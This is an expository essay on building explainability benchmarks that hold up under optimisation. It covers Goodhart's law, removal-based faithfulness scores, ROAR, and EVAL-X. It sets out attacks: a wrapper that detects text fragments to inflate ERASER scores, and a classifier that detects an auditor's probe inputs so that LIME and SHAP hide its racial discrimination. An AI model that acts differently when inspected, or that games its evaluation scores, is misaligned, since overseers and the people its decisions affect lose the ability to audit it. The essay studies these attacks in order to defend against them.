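# Designing benchmarks for explanation methods that hold up when people optimise against them

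## What an explanation benchmark measures and how optimisation distorts it

An explanation benchmark is a standard test that scores explanation methods so that researchers can compare them and see whether newer ones improve on older ones. An explanation method takes a machine-learning model, and usually one input, and returns an account of why the model behaves as it does. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that one in three offered only anecdotal examples as evidence. Many metrics now exist, and *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorted those in 362 publications into 41 groups.

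Once a score exists, people work to raise it. They keep the variant of a method that scores best, train on the score directly, or adjust the test's settings. These are all forms of optimisation pressure. They count as gaming when they raise the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends this.

### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature, such as a word or a pixel, a number for its importance to a model's output. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a film review classifier that labels "I like this movie. The acting is great." as "positive" with confidence 0.7. A feature attribution for this output might give high numbers to "like" and "great" and low ones to "the" and "is".

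A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. One much-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word position to another, and sorted them into seven classes. "Name-mover" heads supply the right name, and "S-inhibition" heads suppress the repeated one.

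Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce a third kind. An SAE is a small network that learns to represent a model's internal activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to give each feature a meaning, which is to show a language model the text that activates the feature and have the model write a description. A feature that responds to "March", "June" and "October" might get the description "names of months".

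A free-text explanation is a sentence or two of ordinary language: "The review is positive because the writer praises the acting."

### Faithful and plausible

A sentence like that can convince a reader and still be false about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's computation. They consider a text generator trained on explanations people wrote. The generator's explanations will tend to sound right, but its training doesn't guarantee that they match what the classifier computed.

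Testing explanations on users does not separate the two. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the odd ones, and make better decisions, although every highlight misstates what the model relied on. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can nearly always find an input on which it goes wrong, and one such failure is weak grounds for calling it unfaithful.

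### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark designer must choose the model to explain, the inputs, the format of an explanation, the score, the reference answer (if there is one) and the rule for reporting results. Two existing benchmarks differ on nearly all of these choices. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects text datasets in which people had marked the snippets that support each answer. *MIB* (2025) tests methods that analyse the internals of language models, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used it.

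| Part | ERASER | MIB, circuit track |
|---|---|---|
| Model explained | The submitter's own | Four fixed language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B |
| Inputs | Seven text datasets | Four tasks, including the John-and-Mary sentences |
| Format | Snippets of the input, or a number per word | Circuits at nine sizes, or an importance number per component or connection |
| Score | Task accuracy, agreement with human snippets, and two faithfulness scores | How well the circuits reproduce the model's preference for the right answer |
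| Reference answer | Human-marked snippets, for the agreement score only | None for the four language models |
| Reporting rule | Public test sets; a "results board" with no favoured metric | Private test set; a leaderboard that stays open |

The MIB score works as follows. The evaluator leaves the circuit alone and sets everything outside it to the values it would take on a counterfactual input, a fixed partner prompt with a different right answer. Let $m$ be the strength of the network's preference for the original answer over the counterfactual one. With $\mathcal{N}$ for the full network, $\mathcal{C}$ for the circuit and $\emptyset$ for an empty circuit, the faithfulness of the circuit is

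$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\emptyset)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\emptyset)}$$

so that $f = 1$ means the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference and $f = 0$ means it does no better than nothing. The evaluator computes $f$ for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 50% of the network, then summarises the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best.

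One advantage of shared tests like this is that they can produce unwelcome results. *MIB* found that SAE features did no better than the plain dimensions of the model's hidden vectors on its other track, where methods have to find where a model represents a given concept.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 observation about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, and explanation scores are vulnerable to all four.

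Choosing the method with the highest score also selects for noise (the regressional variant). Suppose the measured score $M$ is the true quality $G$ plus random error. The method with the highest $M$ probably has both a high $G$ and a lucky error. If quality and error are normally distributed with the same spread, we should expect half of the winner's lead over the average to be luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In circuit discovery, one team in the MIB competition found that a connection's importance score could be positive on one sample of the data and negative on another, so a circuit made of the top-scoring connections will include some that scored high by luck. The team resampled the data and dropped connections whose scores changed sign. That reduces the noise, but Manheim and Garrabrant regard some of this effect as unavoidable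 for any inexact metric.

Extreme values are a different problem, because a score may track quality in the ordinary range but not beyond it. The best submission on the John-and-Mary task for GPT-2 small reached a CPR of 2.43, so some of its circuits must favour the right answer more than twice as strongly as the whole network does, measured from the empty-circuit baseline. A higher value means a closer match to the model only up to $f = 1$. Above that, the match gets worse as the value rises, so someone who maximised CPR to get closer to the model would end up further from it. The organisers recommend CPR for finding components that help performance, and CMD for explaining the model's full algorithm.

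In causal failure, someone raises the score by changing something other than the quality it is meant to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but selecting for length yields longer answers of no higher quality. The equivalent for explanations is agreement with the words people mark as important. If a classifier relies on sensible words in a review, faithful highlights will overlap with the words people mark. But training the highlighter to copy those marks raises the overlap regardless of which words the classifier relies on.

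The adversarial variant requires an agent with its own goals. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper that detects reviews with the highlighted words deleted and outputs zero confidence for them. In the film example, this would raise one ERASER faithfulness score from 0.3 to its maximum of 0.7 without changing the explanation.

The harm from optimising against a benchmark depends on how its errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when over-optimising a measure is merely useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and that long tails make the law more likely to hold. A benchmark with many small errors is therefore probably in less danger than one with a rare but enormous loophole, since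 selecting hard for high scores tends to find rare cases.

### Where the pressure enters

Developers control the explanation method in every set-up, so they can optimise it against the benchmark. They can even build a method that searches directly for the explanation with the best score. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) proves that comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two faithfulness scores in ERASER, depend only on how an explanation ranks the words, and that each is a sum over the steps of that ranking. A text of $L$ words has $L!$ rankings, too many to try, but a beam search (which keeps only the most promising partial rankings at each step) can look for one with a near-best score. Nauta and colleagues consider a similar idea, adding explanation-quality metrics to the training process, the most promising future for the field.

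Optimisation can also distort what a benchmark measures through the model being explained. ERASER submitters supply both the model and the explanations, and the wrapper attack depends on their being able to choose the model. In MIB, the organisers fix the models and participants upload only circuits.

A third route is to fit a method to the evaluator's settings, such as what replaces a deleted word or how large a circuit may be. Developers can do this even in a shared benchmark, where the organisers choose the settings. For example, the MIB evaluator replaces components with counterfactual values. Edge attribution patching, a fast way to estimate the importance of each connection, scored a CMD of 0.03 on the John-and-Mary task for GPT-2 small when it also used counterfactual values, and 0.29 when it used averages. Some of that gap may come from a better method and some from a closer fit to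 the test, but the two can't be separated using the score alone.

The remaining way to raise a score is to submit repeatedly, which is open to anyone who can see the result and try again. ERASER's test sets are public, so nothing limits the number of tries. MIB has a private test set for each of its circuit tasks, and the private John-and-Mary sentences use names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data. But the private set for one of its multiple-choice tasks has only 50 questions, so someone who submits many times could gain a good deal by chance.

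When a paper introduces a method, the same team usually designs the method, chooses the model, sets the evaluation and decides which run to print. An honest team can apply optimisation pressure without noticing, for example by trying several ways of deleting words and keeping the one that gives "sensible" results.

### Why there is rarely an answer key

Image classification is simpler to benchmark. People label the photographs, and the benchmark tests submitted models against the hidden labels. For an explanation, the correct answer is a fact about the inside of a model that nobody understands yet. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could judge whether an explanation was faithful, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human-marked answers do not solve this problem, because they record what a sensible reader would rely on, and models often rely on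 something else. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets about 80% of the John-and-Mary prompts right. A good explanation also has to cover the prompts it gets wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when a heatmap looks strange, the fault may lie with the explanation method or with the model, and inspecting the heatmap more closely will not show which.

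Expert analyses seem a better source of reference answers, but they can contain errors, and a model may have memorised them. Haklay and colleagues tested an automated research agent, which ran on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, against published accounts of circuits for six tasks. The agent did fairly well. However, one attention head that researchers had labelled a "previous-token head" gave its highest attention to the previous word only 42% of the time across 150 ordinary texts. Claude could also recite the John-and-Mary circuit from memory, head by head, without running any experiments. The agent did not rely on memory alone, since its accuracy fell sharply when Haklay and colleagues scrambled most of its experimental results, but a high mark on the John-and-Mary task is still weak evidence of skill at explaining.

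The alternative is ground truth by construction, which means building the data or the model so that the correct explanation is known in advance. For example, developers can train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then check whether a tool finds it. This is called a planted-behaviour model. This approach provides a real answer key, but the models tested may differ from the ones people want to understand.

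Hsia and colleagues propose that a score can serve as a benchmark only if concerted effort to raise it brings about the improvement people wanted. They think ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, met this condition, because lowering the error rate took real advances in computer vision. They do not blame submitters who optimise within the rules, since a benchmark is meant to inspire that effort. Even if an explanation score ranks untuned methods correctly, it fails this condition unless a large effort to raise it would also produce better explanations.

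It is much easier to show that a benchmark fails under optimisation than to show that it holds up. One submission that scores highly with explanations no better than before is enough to show that the score can diverge from explanation quality. Showing that the benchmark holds up requires a second measure of the explanations that the optimisers did not have in view, which is difficult for most models because their correct explanations are unknown.

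## Scores that delete or keep the important features

The most widely used faithfulness scores are removal-based and need no answer key. If an explanation marks the features a model relied on, deleting those features should change the output a lot, and keeping only those should change it little. Removal-based scores measure one or both effects.

### The four standard scores

ERASER's two faithfulness scores apply the idea to text. Let $f(x)$ be the model's confidence in its predicted label when it reads the full text $x$. Let $e$ be the words the explanation highlights and $x \setminus e$ the words left over. Then

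$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(e) - f(x)$$

ERASER originally subtracted the other way round for sufficiency. Hsia and colleagues flipped the sign so that higher is better for both.

In the film review example, the model's confidence in "positive" falls from 0.7 to 0.4 when the highlighted words are removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the highlighted words alone gave a confidence of 0.65, sufficiency would be −0.05. Both scores depend on how many words the explanation may highlight, so evaluators often average over several lengths, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text.

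For images, the usual pair is insertion and deletion. The evaluator ranks the pixels by importance and changes the image step by step in that order. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, write the scores as averages over $S$ steps:

$$\text{Ins} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f(\text{top } s \text{ pixels kept}), \qquad \text{Del} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f(\text{top } s \text{ pixels blanked})$$

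Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, so a good ranking makes the model's confidence rise early, which gives a high average confidence. Deletion starts from the full image and blanks the most important pixels first, so a good ranking gives a low average. The choice of blank (black, the average colour, a blur) can change the results.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't both be close to 1. When we add them, $f(x)$ cancels:

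$$\text{comprehensiveness} + \text{sufficiency} = f(e) - f(x \setminus e) \le 1$$

The bound holds because both remaining terms are probabilities between 0 and 1. For the film review, comprehensiveness is at most 0.7 (if confidence on the leftover words drops to 0) and sufficiency is at most 0.3 (if confidence on the highlighted words rises to 1).

Because the model's confidence on the actual review cancels out, the sum depends only on its confidence on two fragments of text once the label and the highlights are fixed. This is also a weakness, since anyone who controls how the model treats fragments can control the sum.

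### The wrapper attack

Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper that takes that control. It goes around an existing model and explanation method, and works as follows.

1. They run the explanation method on every training text and save three versions of each: the full text, the highlighted words alone, and the text without the highlighted words.
2. They train a second classifier, the case detector, to tell these versions apart and to name the predicted label that each fragment came from. With two labels there are five cases: full text, and two kinds of fragment for each label.
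3. At test time, every input goes to the detector first. If it detects a full text, the original model handles it as usual.
4. If it detects the highlighted words from a "positive" text, the wrapper outputs confidence 1 for "positive". If it detects the leftover words from a "positive" text, it outputs confidence 0 for "positive" and 1 for some other label.

With a perfect detector, a text with original confidence $c$ gets a comprehensiveness of $c$ and a sufficiency of $1 - c$. These add up to 1, the maximum total. In the film example, comprehensiveness reaches its maximum because the confidence on the leftover words drops from 0.4 to 0.

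They tested the wrapper on ERASER's datasets with BERT, a standard language model, and let each explanation highlight 10% of the words. One of the methods was LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model whose weights serve as importance numbers. Another was integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature on a path from a blank input to the real one. These are the results on Movies, the film review dataset:

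| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The predictions on full reviews were the same in every case, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 92.4. Sufficiency changed little because the original model's average confidence on the highlighted words alone was already 85.8%, which left little room to rise. Comprehensiveness had far more room to improve, because the model's average confidence on the leftover words was 77.7%, and the ideal is zero.

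The most damaging result is in the last row. Randomly chosen words contain no information about the model, yet with the wrapper they score 0.65, well above the 0.38 of unwrapped LIME. The published figures for random words are identical for Movies and for BoolQ, a yes/no question dataset, so one set may have been copied by mistake. The conclusion holds either way, because on a third dataset, MultiRC, wrapped random words scored 0.75 while the best unwrapped method scored 0.31.

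How far the scores rise depends on the detector. On BoolQ with LIME, the detector was right 99.8% of the time and the two scores summed to 1.00. On a dataset of medical trial reports, its accuracy was between 77.5% and 88.9%, and the sums were between 0.50 and 0.79. These sums are still a large gain, since no unwrapped method had a sum above 0.04 on that dataset.

### The earlier attack on LIME and SHAP

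The trick descends from an attack with a different target. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier and has to let a regulator inspect it. The regulator uses LIME or SHAP, a related method that takes its weighting from game theory. Both methods learn about the classifier by querying it on altered inputs, and the altered inputs look different from real ones. The company can therefore deploy

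$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the discriminatory classifier and $\psi$ is a harmless one. Real people get decisions from $f$, and the explanation mostly describes $\psi$.

One of their tests used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. Their $f$ predicted reoffending from race alone, and their $\psi$ used a made-up feature unrelated to race. The detector was an off-the-shelf random forest classifier. After the attack, LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every held-out defendant, and SHAP did so for 84%. When $\psi$ used two made-up features, the attack kept race out of first place in SHAP's ranking for only 67% of defendants, because SHAP's importance scores have to add up to a fixed total and so tend to spread over several features.

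The attack worked well against LIME once its detector's F1 score passed about 0.8. It started to have an effect against SHAP at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid race completely. The disguised classifier used against SHAP also disagreed with the original on between 9% and 25% of held-out cases, depending on the dataset.

Defenders have had some success detecting classifiers that treat altered inputs differently from real ones. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) does this with anomaly detection, and finds SHAP easier to defend than LIME because SHAP's altered inputs are more realistic. It doesn't consider a classifier that treats altered inputs differently only some of the time. *SHLIME* (2025) also finds that LIME's altered inputs are easy to tell from real data.

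Hsia and colleagues changed an explanation's score without changing the explanation, so inspecting the explanations for signs of tampering would find nothing. This makes their approach a more direct threat to a benchmark than that of Slack and colleagues, who changed the explanation to hide a fact about the model.

### Why unusual inputs distort honest scores too

Both attacks work because a text with words missing, or an image with most pixels blanked, is unlike anything in the model's training data (out of distribution). This is a problem for removal-based scores even when nobody is cheating.

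Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, blanked a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained from scratch on images with 90% of the pixels blanked reached 63.53%. So most of the information needed to classify the images was still there, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images. When confidence drops after a deletion, the score doesn't separate the effect of lost evidence from the effect of unfamiliar input.

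Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument is incomplete. If we are explaining one particular trained model, its confidence clearly dropped because someone replaced the features. A model that had seen such inputs in training might have reacted differently, but it would have been a different model.

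Hase and colleagues argue that these scores can partly measure something the model didn't learn from data. Suppose we train BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, and we "delete" a word by replacing it with a special mask token. Every deletion then gives the same input, a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data. The model's output on it therefore depends mostly on the model's starting point and training settings, not on anything it learned from that data. The comprehensiveness of highlighting "great" is $f(\text{great}) - f(\text{mask})$, so half of the formula is nearly arbitrary. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. Hase and colleagues use Jacovi and Goldberg's term "socially misaligned" for explanations and scores whose meaning differs from what people expect.

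I think this also best explains why the wrapper reduces accuracy on real text so little. The training data barely constrains what a model does with fragments, so the model's owner can choose that behaviour almost freely.

### Training the model on the score

A developer can also raise a removal-based score with no detector at all, by training the model. Yoshikawa and Iwata do this openly, as a way to get better explanations. Their method, ID-ExpO, starts from a trained classifier and an explanation method such as LIME or Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions using the activations and gradients of one of the network's layers. It then fine-tunes the classifier to minimise

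$$\ell_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1 \Omega_{\text{Ins}} + \lambda_2 \Omega_{\text{Del}} + \lambda_3 \lVert \phi \rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The second falls when the insertion score rises, the third falls when the deletion score improves, and the last keeps the importance numbers $\phi$ from growing without limit. The original scores have a hard cut-off between the top $s$ pixels and the rest, so they provide no useful gradient for training. ID-ExpO replaces the cut-off with a smooth curve, which partly keeps and partly blanks pixels near the boundary.

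With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, both the insertion and deletion scores improved for 57.8% of 1,000 sampled test images, compared with 34.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Both scores got worse for 6.9%, compared with 11.1%. Accuracy was about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning when the developers gave accuracy enough weight in choosing their settings.

Yoshikawa and Iwata give two reasons to think this improvement is real. A third score that they did not train on, sensitivity-n, also rose. It measures how well the importance numbers of randomly blanked parts of the image predict the fall in confidence. They also argue that fine-tuning on partly blanked images makes the classifier less erratic on such images, so the higher scores are less likely to be a side effect of strange inputs.

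Both points have some merit, but sensitivity-n also depends on the classifier's behaviour on blanked images, which the fine-tuning changed. The deletion term trains the classifier to be less confident when the highlighted pixels are missing, even if the remaining pixels still show the object, and the wrapper uses a rule to produce the same effect.

The important difference is that ID-ExpO uses the same weights for full and blanked images, so the classifier may actually come to rely on the highlighted regions. If so, the new classifier's explanations are more faithful, which benefits anyone who deploys it. But Grad-CAM itself does not change, so a leaderboard that let entrants fine-tune the classifier would credit the explanation method for a change in the classifier.

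### Searching for the explanation with the best score

The remaining approach is to keep the model fixed and search for the explanation that scores highest. Hase and colleagues treat this as a legitimate way to explain. They compared several search procedures with established methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, on six text datasets, giving each the same amount of compute. Only their own Parallel Local Search consistently beat random search, and it outscored the second-best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness.

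In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised heatmaps for image classifiers directly for the insertion score. They adjusted a set of nested masks, each keeping a different share of the image, to make the classifier as confident as possible at every step of the insertion curve. They then averaged the masks to get one ranking of the pixels. On ImageNet, with the classifier ResNet50, this ranking reached an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best of eleven existing methods, but the heatmaps were scattered fragments.

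To find out where the confidence came from, they checked whether it depended on the internal features behind the original prediction. For each image, they switched off channels (the network's internal feature detectors) in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss hurt the original prediction most, until the classifier's confidence had halved. Then they recomputed the insertion score with those channels still off. The ratio

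$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the channels on}}$$

is low if the explanation works through the same features as the original prediction. For the established methods in their main comparison, $\rho$ was between 0.38 and 0.46 on ResNet50. For the optimised explanations it was 0.82. Most of their score survived without the features that had supported the prediction. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. As a control on another classifier, VGG16, they switched off the same number of random channels, and this left every method's score almost unchanged.

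A second check ran the optimiser on an all-black image, which contains no evidence for any category, with each of ImageNet's other categories as the target. The resulting masks made ResNet50 predict the target category 97.1% of the time, so the pattern of masking was creating the evidence by itself.

The proposed remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any step of the optimisation that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. The stricter version lowered $\rho$ on ResNet50 to 0.42 and the black-image rate to 0.1%. Its insertion score was still 0.590, slightly above the existing methods, so the constraint removed most of the gain from optimising but not all of it.

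Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that these checks have limits. Blanking part of an image always changes the network's internal state to some degree, and no value of $\rho$ marks the point where an explanation becomes unfaithful. On DeiT-Small, a classifier with a different architecture, a patch-based version of $\rho$ was 0.453 for the optimised explanations and 0.467 for an established method, so it did not separate them, though the black-image test did. One of their ClipGrad variants had an unremarkable $\rho$ on VGG16 but failed the black-image test 95.2% of the time, which is a good reason to run both checks.

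### What separates improvement from gaming

All three routes can be within the rules of some benchmark, so the rules don't settle the question. It is more useful to check whether results also improve on a measure that doesn't share the score's weakness.

The wrapper fails this test by design, because it leaves predictions and explanations on real reviews unchanged, so neither could have improved. The unconstrained search also fails. Even deletion, a score closely related to insertion, was enough to raise suspicion, because the optimised explanations had the worst deletion scores of any method compared on ImageNet. On ResNet50 they scored 0.207, against 0.149 for the worst existing method.

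People who ask why a classifier labelled a photograph "dog" want to know what led to that prediction. The search may not find this, since the black-image result shows that it can produce a confident "dog" when there is no photograph. If sufficiency means only that these pixels are enough to produce the prediction, by whatever route, then the search supports a coherent claim about the classifier and may help find its weak points.

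ID-ExpO is harder to judge. Its gain on sensitivity-n is only weak evidence of improvement, because sensitivity-n and the scores ID-ExpO optimises both depend on blanked images. It would help to know whether fine-tuning made the classifier's predictions on full images depend more on the highlighted regions. A check on internal features would test this more directly than another masking score.

### Removing features and retraining

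Hooker and colleagues proposed the best-known repair, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator uses the explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, then replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour. The evaluator then trains a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall in accuracy means a better explanation. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting to average out chance differences.

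The new classifier has seen blanked images throughout training, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it. In a synthetic test with 16 features, only four of which were informative, Hooker and colleagues scored the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly and the ranking looked reasonable. With ROAR, accuracy stayed flat until the evaluator had removed all 12 useless features, which showed that the ranking was bad. ROAR also defeats the wrapper, because the evaluator never runs the submitter's model on a fragment.

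On three large datasets of real images, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than random rankings. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues admit this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely also informative to the original model. *GANMEX* (2020) replies that retraining shows more about which features matter in the dataset than about which ones a particular model uses. For example, if two features contain the same information and the model uses only one, a faithful explanation highlights that one, but the retrained model switches to the other. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the faithful explanation gets no credit. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing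 different fractions of the features and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which can reveal that redundancy exists but not which copy the original model used.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that ROAR can also be optimised without learning anything about the model. Their argument uses the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Blurring a heatmap without looking at the model again therefore can't add information about the model, so a benchmark that measures such information should not systematically score blurred heatmaps higher than the originals.

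ROAR can prefer an explanation that carries no information about the model. In a small example, the inputs are two fair coin flips, and the correct label is the result of the first. The model treats the first coin as important half the time and the second coin the other half, and a faithful explanation reports which. Removing the reported coin leaves the label visible in half of the cases. If an explanation always names the first coin, the label is removed every time, so ROAR scores that explanation higher, even though it is the same whatever the model does.

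The same thing happens with real images. Song and colleagues applied two simple blurring filters to heatmaps from several methods, across three datasets and three removal levels. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 of 81 with the other. On ROAD, a later variant of ROAR, the counts were 76 and 78. The direction was very consistent, though many of the differences were small and Grad-CAM showed no clear pattern.

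The likely reason is the shape of what gets removed. Scattered missing pixels are easy to fill in from their neighbours, but a solid missing block is not. On a dataset of bird photographs, a model retrained with a random half of the pixels removed reached 71% accuracy, while one retrained with a random rectangle of the same size removed reached 28%. This casts some doubt on the original ranking of methods too, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two top methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels. Part of the top methods' lead may therefore come from the shape of what they removed.

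### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues propose changing the model's training instead of retraining for each explanation method. They add a second copy of every training text, randomly mask all but 5% to 50% of its words, and give it the same label as the full text. The model therefore learns to handle fragments as normal inputs. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

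This has two advantages over ROAR. The evaluator can score a single explanation of a single prediction, whereas ROAR can only score a method across a whole dataset. The evaluator also computes the score with the same model that the explanation describes. Hase and colleagues make the second point against EVAL-X, a benchmark that uses a separately trained model to score explanations.

People can rely on masked training to evaluate explanations only when the masked-trained model is the one they use. If a company has already deployed a classifier trained the ordinary way, a masked-trained copy is a different model, and a good score for an explanation of the copy doesn't automatically apply to the original.

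Hsia and colleagues are sceptical more broadly, arguing that making the fragments familiar to the model removes one flaw in removal-based scores but gives no positive reason to think the scores measure anything useful. How a model behaves on fragments is still a separate question from how it behaves on whole documents, even if it was trained on both.

Masked training also doesn't stop the wrapper by itself. It adds fragments to the model's training data, but they remain easy to tell apart from full texts, so a submitter could train a model on masked inputs and then put a case detector in front of it. To prevent this, the benchmark's organisers have to supply the model, or at least train it. Entrants could still search for whichever explanation scores best on the fixed model.

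## Explanations that give away the answer

In some classifiers with built-in explanations, a selector reads the whole text and picks out a few words, and a predictor sees only those words and outputs a label. This design doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, even though the predictor can't use words it never sees. Hsia and colleagues describe a selector that picks a full stop whenever it judges a review positive and a comma whenever it judges it negative. The predictor can always recover the label from the punctuation mark, but a reader learns nothing about why the review is positive or negative. This is an encoding explanation, one whose choice of features gives away the label instead of showing the evidence for it.

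### Why selectors learn a code

Nobody has to intend this. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that it follows from training the selector and the predictor together, as published methods such as L2X and INVASE do. The joint objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x, s)) - \lambda R(s)\right]$$

where $y$ is the true label, $s$ is the selector's choice of features, $m(x,s)$ is the input with everything else masked, and $R(s)$ is a penalty that grows with the number of features selected. (L2X sets a fixed limit on the number instead.) The objective rewards correct predictions from few features, and a code achieves this more cheaply than evidence does. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 positions, so the position of a single visible pixel is more than enough to signal one of ten digits. Jethani and colleagues prove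 that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution under such a penalty never selects more than one feature.

They also saw this happen on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, when they let L2X select one pixel per image. L2X's predictor was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw every pixel.

Encoding can be much harder to spot when the selected features are real evidence. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, makes a heart scan the most informative test, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can show the scan when troponin is abnormal and the X-ray when it is normal, without ever showing the troponin result. The predictor can then infer that result from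 which image it receives. Each explanation looks sensible but omits the troponin result, which mattered for every patient.

ROAR's retraining doesn't expose the code, because the new classifier can learn it from the pattern of masking, just as the original predictor did.

### An evaluator that has never seen the code

Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X as a test for encoding. It uses an evaluator model that has had no chance to learn the code.

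1. The evaluator's developers take the training inputs and mask each feature with probability one half, ignoring what the input contains.
2. They train the evaluator to predict the true label from whatever is left.
3. They run the explanation method on test inputs and keep only the features it selects.
4. They measure the evaluator's accuracy on these partial inputs and compare it with the accuracy of the classifier that produced the explanations.

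Random masks contain no information about the label, so the evaluator learns only what the visible features reveal. Given only a full stop, it has to guess. A sharp drop in accuracy therefore suggests encoding, and Hsia and colleagues set the threshold at 10 points.

On MNIST, accuracy for L2X's single pixels fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to chance with ten digits. INVASE fell from 93.1% to 50.3%.

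Jethani and colleagues use the same idea to produce explanations. Their method, REAL-X, first trains the predictor on random masks so that it can't adapt to the selector, then trains the selector to find a few features that this predictor can use. On MNIST its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. They also asked two radiologists to rank four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for the next best method. This is good evidence that the regions made medical sense, though radiologists can't tell from the regions alone whether the classifier used them.

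EVAL-X has a similar limitation. Its evaluator learns from true labels and never queries the classifier, so the wrapper attack on ERASER doesn't work against it. But for the same reason, EVAL-X tests whether the selected words are evidence for the label in general, and the classifier may have relied on other words.

### Two ways to beat EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues attacked EVAL-X on the Movies dataset with explanations that use the classifier's predicted label and nothing else about the classifier.

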